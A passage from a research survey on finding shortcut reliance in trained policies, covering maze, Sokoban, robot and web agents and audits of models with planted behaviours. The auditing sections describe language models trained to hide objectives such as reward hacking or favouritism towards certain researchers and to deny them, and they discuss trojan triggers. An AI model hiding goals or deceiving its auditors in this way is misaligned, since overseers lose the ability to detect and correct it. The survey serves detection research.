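*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, examines activations closer to the output. One channel seems to mean "go up". In mazes like the training ones, a high total activation in this channel meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the activation was high, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it towards the corner and away from the cheese. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

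The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up in those mazes, and removing any upward tendency would probably help. The experiment therefore shows that the channel causes upward moves, but not that it represents the corner. It is still unknown why the channel responds to the route to the corner.

Neither study found a shortcut that behavioural tests had missed. Moving the cheese had already shown the mouse's attraction to the corner. The internal tests located some of the activations involved and let researchers change the mouse's route without retraining it.

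### How a Sokoban network plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. It carries activations over from one move to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

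The researchers labelled the network's 96 channels by hand and called 59 of them *path channels* because they hold its planned moves. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the 40 or so after that.

The network builds its plan through weights that connect each square to its neighbours:

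1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It extends them more strongly in a straight line than around a turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

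To test their labels, the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels remembered from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

They also edited the channels to change the agent's next move. The table shows how often this worked, along with the results for directions that earlier researchers had found with linear probes.

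| What the researchers edited | Agent made the chosen move |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for agent moves | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative because those channels are close to the output and hold little except the next move. The 86.3% is better evidence about the plan. The agent-path channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, so including the moves when it was pushing one lowered their score. The researchers attribute the probes' lower scores to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so a probe can also rely on a spurious variable.

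This analysis found a reliance that isn't visible in ordinary play. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. But the path channels don't measure length, and the network seems to take whichever path connects first. To test this, the researchers used a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and put a partly finished plan for each into the network's memory. The network chose the longer route when both plans were two squares short of the target, but the shorter route when its plan was two squares short and the longer route's plan was three.

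In ordinary play, both plans start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the first to connect is usually also the shorter one. The network relies on this correlation, which its own way of planning creates. The evidence comes from one specially built level with an artificial starting memory, and the reliance may be harmless in normal use. But it would have been very hard to tell from ordinary games whether the network prefers short paths or paths that connect quickly.

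Behavioural tests had already shown that the network, which trained on 10 × 10 levels, failed on some larger ones. Internal analysis then found that the plan's activations fade as a path gets longer, so the network in effect relies on boxes being fairly close to their targets. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let the network solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before. This is good evidence that the fading activations caused the failures.

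The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained from different random starting points. But they couldn't label 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes alters the plan for no apparent reason. This could be another case of the network relying on something irrelevant, but the researchers noticed it in the agent's behaviour, and their internal analysis hasn't explained it.

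### A map that researchers could decode but not edit

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model received a text drawing of a grid that showed walls, the model's position and a goal, and it chose one move at a time.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict what was in each cell. A small neural network predicted about 70% of cells correctly. On 11 × 11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded map was blurry and showed walls poorly, but the most likely positions it gave for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones.

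If the model navigates by this map, its mistakes should make sense on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid. But moves that were right only on the real grid were at least as common as moves that were right only on the decoded map. By a rough calculation from their figures, the shares were about 9% and 1% of all moves on 7 × 7 grids, and about 13% each on 15 × 15 grids. The researchers think that reducing a blurry map to one position each for the agent and the goal may explain part of this mismatch. Allowing several candidate positions made the map fit more of the moves, but it also makes any move more likely to count as right.

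They then tested whether changing the activations would change the move. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right in both. They kept only the pairs where the model chose correctly in both grids. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, either at the words describing the grid or at the points where the probes had read the map. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts across three layers.

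Copying all the layers at once did change the move. When both grids called for the same move, copying left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure doesn't simply disrupt the model.

The probes therefore show that a layer contains information about the grid, but not that the model uses it there. The decoded map might be a by-product that doesn't affect the move, or the model may hold the same information in several layers, so that replacing one copy isn't enough. Arghal and colleagues favour the second explanation, but the all-layer result doesn't settle the question, because replacing every layer's activations at the words that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. Replacing the activations in only several neighbouring layers would be more informative.

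The clearest sign of a shortcut in this study came from the model's behaviour. In some grids, the researchers placed a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, but they didn't look for this association in its activations.

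### Steering a robot by its internal vocabulary

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited networks that control robots. These networks start as models of images and text, then learn to output movements. Many of their neurons add a fixed vector to the network's running total, and a researcher can calculate which words that vector would favour if it went straight to the output. Häon and colleagues picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a chosen value.

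In simulated household tasks, the model OpenVLA made movements that were on average 27.73% larger when its "fast" neurons were edited than when its "slow" ones were. This compares the two edits with each other, so it doesn't show how much either changed the robot's normal speed. In another test, "up" neurons had much more effect in the later layers than in the early ones.

The team also tested the model π0-FAST on a real robot arm, after training it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed but weren't labeled for either. The "low" edit produced the lowest path and the "slow" edit the smallest steps, but "high" and "fast" gave about the same results as no edit. Editing random neurons had little effect, which suggests the choice of neurons matters. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than editing the neurons. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the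 unedited model's movements while the researchers recorded what the edited versions would have done, so they didn't test whether the robot could finish the task at the slower speed.

Häon and colleagues did not look for or find shortcuts. They show that activating certain neurons can change a robot's movements, but not that the robot normally uses those neurons to control its speed. They also warn that a neuron's apparent meaning can vary between models and tasks, and that a "slow" group might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

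An analyst looking for a shortcut would have to choose neurons associated with something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the table. If suppressing those neurons changed which object the robot reached for, that would be evidence of a shortcut. The analyst would then need to confirm it by changing the colour of the real table.

### A web agent that invents page elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on the used-car site CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include.

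A linear probe could often predict an invented action before the model had written anything. Given one step with an invented action and one with a valid action, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. The researchers then trained probes at other points and used their directions to steer the model. The best version corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held throughout, the share of invented actions would fall from 33% to about 10%.

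The 85% estimate is probably optimistic. It is the highest correction rate among 30 combinations of layer, position and strength, and judging from the reported percentages, the test appears to have included only 41 invented actions. When the researchers presented the list of actions in a different format, the same edit corrected only 58%. The direction had evidently picked up something about the original format as well as the failure, so, like the Sokoban probes, it relied partly on a coincidence in its training data.

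Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network did much worse. The best of many edits to its components corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. The input that mattered also varied from step to step. Corrupting the list of actions changed the model's choice in some cases, but in about half the valid steps the model had used the same element earlier and could copy it from its history.

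Matching pairs of runs were hard to construct. When the chosen action was removed from the list, the model invented one only 38% of the time. By the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of cases, and the runs were often on quite different pages, so swapping their activations would no longer have isolated a single difference.

Aghzal and colleagues call their explanation partial. Comparing each action with the list reveals the failure without any need to look inside the network, but the internal evidence suggests a possible cause. In the later layers, the model's predictions in failed cases settled on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model may be assuming that a website has a search box, which is true of many sites but not of every page. An analyst could test this by giving the agent two copies of a page that differ only in whether a search box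 is available.

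## How often do these methods miss a shortcut or report a false one?

Nobody knows for certain why Aghzal and colleagues' web agent invents search boxes, so nobody can score an explanation of it as right or wrong. The same problem arises with most trained policies. To measure a detection method's reliability, researchers need policies whose shortcuts they already know, and the surest way to get them is to plant the shortcuts. Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they tested their method on models trained to please a known party. A method that reported a shortcut in every policy would never miss one, so researchers also need policies without the shortcut to measure how often the method reports a false one.

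### When the tester doesn't know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a trial on image classifiers. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on the signal if adding it to other images made the classifier predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the classifier did so less than 10% of the time.

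The study tested saliency maps, TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on user-specified concepts, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer. When the tester knew about the tag and chose images containing it, the saliency maps highlighted it. When the tester had only images without the tag, the explanations gave no reliable sign of a problem, since a map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. The blur was hard to detect even when the tester knew about it.

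The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, uninformed | Normal classifier, informed | Shortcut classifier, uninformed | Shortcut classifier, informed |
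|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed people who used TCAV tended to reject the classifier with the shortcut. Saliency maps and TCAV made the uninformed group more cautious, but a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a deployment. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown signals after all.

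Newer methods use language models to suggest what the signal might be. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested one by planting five sounds in training recordings, four of which the classifiers learned to rely on. The method named three of these precisely but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on classifiers that hadn't learned a shortcut. These results are encouraging, but three successes in four are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

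### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

In 2025, Marks and colleagues held an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do. Three of the four teams found its hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Games like this are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards, so *AuditBench* used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor.

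Each of the 56 models was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it when asked. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examined or changed the target's activations helped less, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs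 on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

These are only hit rates. Every model had a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the benchmark can't measure how often the auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted something closer to a policy's reliance on particular variables. They trained 720 small models to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten given facts. The auditor saw the model's answers to ten random cases, then had to work out the rule and predict the model's answers to new cases. In the table, the score for finding the facts falls when the auditor names facts the rule doesn't use or omits facts it does. The gradient method estimates how strongly each fact affects the model's output.

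| Facts in the rule | Correct predictions, answers only | Correct predictions, with gradient method | Score for finding the facts, answers only | Score for finding the facts, with gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so with four facts the auditor had learned very little about the rule as a whole. The gradient method still gave the auditor some information about which facts mattered, which may be enough for an analyst looking for a shortcut to choose the next experiment. Most of the other internal methods were no better than the answers alone. The models' own explanations raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% when Zhong and colleagues had trained the models to explain themselves truthfully,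 but lowered it slightly when the models had been trained to mislead.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted medical shortcuts in models, such as a tendency to choose a lower dose if the patient was Asian. Their auditor investigated 163 models, starting with ten examples of the biased answers. It found the bias involving race most often, followed by gender and then age. When the auditor could use only conversation, its success closely followed how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79), so it was weakest on biases that a person reading the reasoning would also miss.

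### Trials on game and robot policies

There seems to be no comparable benchmark for shortcuts in game or robot policies. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, included agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it concerned triggers that an attacker inserts.

A few small studies have tested whether people can find a flaw in an agent. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) showed non-experts altered Space Invaders screens that would change each of two agents' actions, then asked which agent was flawed. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used an agent that couldn't see its own laser cannon. The altered screens for this agent never moved the cannon, while those for a normal agent sometimes did. To find the flaw, a person would have to notice that the cannon never moves, which is difficult. In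 *ACTER* (2024), people who saw which alternative actions would have prevented a failure picked the right correction in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for people who saw only which actions had caused the failure.

The nearest trial on a real robot is the bookshelf experiment with the white background, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also describes. The method traced the failures to the right demonstrations, but the experiment planted only one correlation, which is too few to estimate a hit rate. Yang and colleagues planted several tags in their language-model agents, but they already knew which tags to test, so they measured the strength of the shortcuts rather than an analyst's chance of finding them.

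*PerturBot* (2026) proposes a score that could make such trials easier to compare. It uses two kinds of edit to a robot's input: harmless edits, which shouldn't change the action, and edits that should change it by a known amount. R measures how much the action changes under harmless edits, relative to the size of the correct action. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes under the other edits. With both limited to between 0 and 1, the score is

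2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A robot that ignores its instruction scores 0 because its S is 0, even though its R may be a perfect 0. It also scores 0 if it reacts to everything, because its R is then 1. Computing the score doesn't require running full episodes, but the score covers only the edits the analyst thought of.

### How many episodes a test needs

If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n episodes without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 episodes and about 0.3% after 1,000.

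The bound applies only to the process that generated the episodes. The agent that followed the floor in the grass-and-sand maze could pass 300 matched mazes and still fail in nearly every mismatched one. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the robot tried, not how many attempts it made.

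Comparing two conditions takes more episodes. An analyst who wants to know whether changing the floor affects a policy's choice of direction might aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a test at the 5% level, the number of episodes per condition is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 episodes per condition, while distinguishing 50% from 70% takes about 90.

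Robot experiments are usually much smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, without confidence intervals or paired tests. With 20 trials per condition, an analyst would have 80% power only for a difference as large as 50% versus nearly 90%. Experiments of this size would miss most shortcuts that have a moderate effect on a robot's behaviour.

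Pairing the episodes helps, because only pairs with different outcomes count as evidence of an effect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs for detecting a 20-point difference, which is consistent with outcomes differing in about 30% of pairs. Detecting a difference as small as 5 points on real hardware still takes 600 to 1,500 pairs, according to Arkhangelskiy.

The test needs fewer episodes if the simulator can replay the same random numbers with each floor. If changing the floor switches some right turns to left and never the reverse, six switches are enough for significance at the 5% level, since chance would make all six go the same way only about 3% of the time. If the floor changes 5% of the turns, about 160 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six switches, compared with 1,560 unpaired episodes per condition. If replay is exact, even one changed turn proves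 that the floor affected the policy in that maze, and the other pairs are needed only to estimate how often it does.

### Testing many variables

An analyst who tests 100 harmless variables at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms, and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. If two more variables are real shortcuts and each test has 80% power, the analyst will on average find 1.6 real shortcuts and report 5 false ones, so only about a quarter of the reported shortcuts will be real.

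One remedy is to test each variable at the 0.05% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among 100 tests below 5%. But distinguishing 50% from 55% then takes about 3,700 episodes per condition. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.0005, and reports every variable up to that point. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false reports is at most 5%. Repeating the experiment on fresh episodes also helps, because a harmless variable is flagged in both of two independent tests at the 5% level only once in 400 times.

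*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines these safeguards in a search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for the word "never". The software keeps those that pass a Benjamini–Hochberg test and then a second test on held-out data. These tests show only that a pattern correlates with a label in the dataset. Another model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing their meaning, and the software checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

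On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rewriting step confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for the classifier BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. The confirmed patterns included two biases that earlier researchers had found by hand. On a sentiment task, the method found that the classifier exploited none of the patterns. Without the rewriting step, it would have reported correlations in the data as faults in the classifier.

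### Why tests miss shortcuts

The simplest reason a method misses a shortcut is that nobody tested the variable. *Predictive Red Teaming* reports that changing the table height by a few centimetres lowered a robot policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the policy had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied positions. A person standing closer to the table than in training had almost no effect, although that looks like a more serious disturbance. An analyst who tested the effect of people nearby but not of table height would have approved the policy.

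Two cues can also give the same information, as when a first name and a women's sports team both reveal an applicant's gender on a CV. The analyst can remove both cues and can also show each one alone in an otherwise neutral input. *MiMu* (2025) cites evidence from image recognition that shortcuts come in multiples and that reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on others. Even if a policy passes a test after its developers fix one shortcut, it may therefore need to be tested again for the others.

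Checking for such pairs takes many tests, since 100 variables form 4,950 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava's method usually removes all the confirmed patterns in a sentence together, which avoids this kind of miss but makes it harder to tell which pattern was responsible. So on one task they also ran a stricter version that removed a single pattern and kept the others.

Other cues matter only when a rare combination of conditions holds. If there are three independent conditions, each present in a tenth of episodes, an analyst who changes the cue in 300 random episodes has a 74% chance of never seeing all three together. The same problem explains much of the decline in Zhong and colleagues' results. A rule with four facts divides the cases into 16 groups, and ten random cases miss more than half of the groups on average. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the auditor choose its own cases. In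 *AuditBench*, the auditor rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by conversation alone. With a tool that made the model write users' messages, the auditor discovered it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often said that they worked at Anthropic.

### False alarms from unnatural inputs

An intervention can make a sound policy look faulty by putting it in a situation that makes no sense. Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to images and made saliency maps for classifiers that ignored it, and the maps still highlighted the tag. On dog breeds, one common kind of map had a similarity of 0.76 to a map of the tag alone when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't, so the highlighting was almost no evidence of a shortcut.

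Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations inside a network can be similarly misleading. In *AuditBench*, models under the honesty intervention often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

Edited images carry the same risk. *Predictive Red Teaming* uses an image generator to change a robot's camera images, for instance by adding a bin beside the table, and predicts failure when the policy's internal representation of the edited image is unlike those of its training images. A badly drawn bin could also trigger that prediction, so a second model compares four versions of each edit and discards the image if none shows the intended change. Image editing can't test changes that a camera doesn't record, such as a change in an object's weight.

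### Whether simulator findings hold in the real world

Simulators also produce false alarms. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests that repeated simulated driving scenarios with a real car on a track. In eight track runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car was unsafe in only five, including one collision. Of the runs predicted to be safe or marginally safe, 93.3% were safe, but in one of them the car came within 1.94 metres of a pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

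Repeating a failed test in other simulators can expose some of these errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators and counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This rule could discard a real failure that only one simulator models correctly. It also can't find a failure that no simulator reproduces. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that some failures of a small self-driving car appeared only in the physical world.

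Recent robot simulators rank policies well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and 752 real attempts to pick up objects, though its estimates for opening and closing things are less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for success rates on general manipulation and 0.84 for total scores. Simulated success rates can still be wrong, even when the ranking is good. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies averaged 50% and 55% on the real robot but 41% and 43.5% in simulation.

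A high correlation between simulated and real performance across policies doesn't show that a particular cue has the same effect in the simulator and on the robot. If some policies are good and others very poor, almost any simulator will rank them correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* warns that the correlation can be unstable when the policies are all about equally good. The paper also argues that a realistic appearance can't replace paired measurements. To validate a causal finding, an analyst would make the same change in the simulator and on the robot, and compare the two effects.

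*Predictive Red Teaming* comes close to this, but it uses edited images instead of a simulator. Its predictions for twelve changes differed from the real success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. That is accurate enough to detect the effect of table height, but errors this large could hide a 15-point drop caused by a shortcut.

### Do planted shortcuts resemble natural ones?

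The hit rates are useful only if planted shortcuts are about as hard to find as those that arise naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each habit about equally often, but how easily internal methods detected a habit still varied greatly. Habits were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed examples of them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural habit would arise. They were generally harder still when the model had learned them by imitating another model's outputs.

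Planting can leave clues that a natural shortcut wouldn't. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed a planted one, because of quirks in the documents used to plant it. But planting can also damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that some of Zhong and colleagues' models, which had learned to answer only yes or no, gave no reasons when asked for an explanation. A more realistic model isn't always harder to audit. Among Wang and colleagues' own models with the race bias, those that kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, though with the gender bias, models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less.

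Research on hidden triggers gives a more direct comparison. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses, for example when a network learns to associate cows with grass. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. These counted as false alarms in the competition, but an analyst looking for shortcuts might have wanted to know about them.

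Methods built for planted triggers can also miss natural ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), existing scanners found at most 65 natural triggers in 56 downloaded models, while the paper's new detectors found 315. Some of these triggers may come from real similarities between classes rather than coincidences in the training data, so the comparison applies only partly to shortcuts.

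Researchers can make planted shortcuts more natural by planting only a coincidence and then training the policy as usual, so that it may or may not learn to rely on it. CoinRun worked this way, as did the audio trial, where the classifiers ignored one of the five planted sounds. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that when several cues predict the answer equally well, networks tend to rely on the simpler ones, for example colour over orientation. A trial that forces a network to use a complicated cue may therefore test a kind of shortcut that ordinary training seldom produces.
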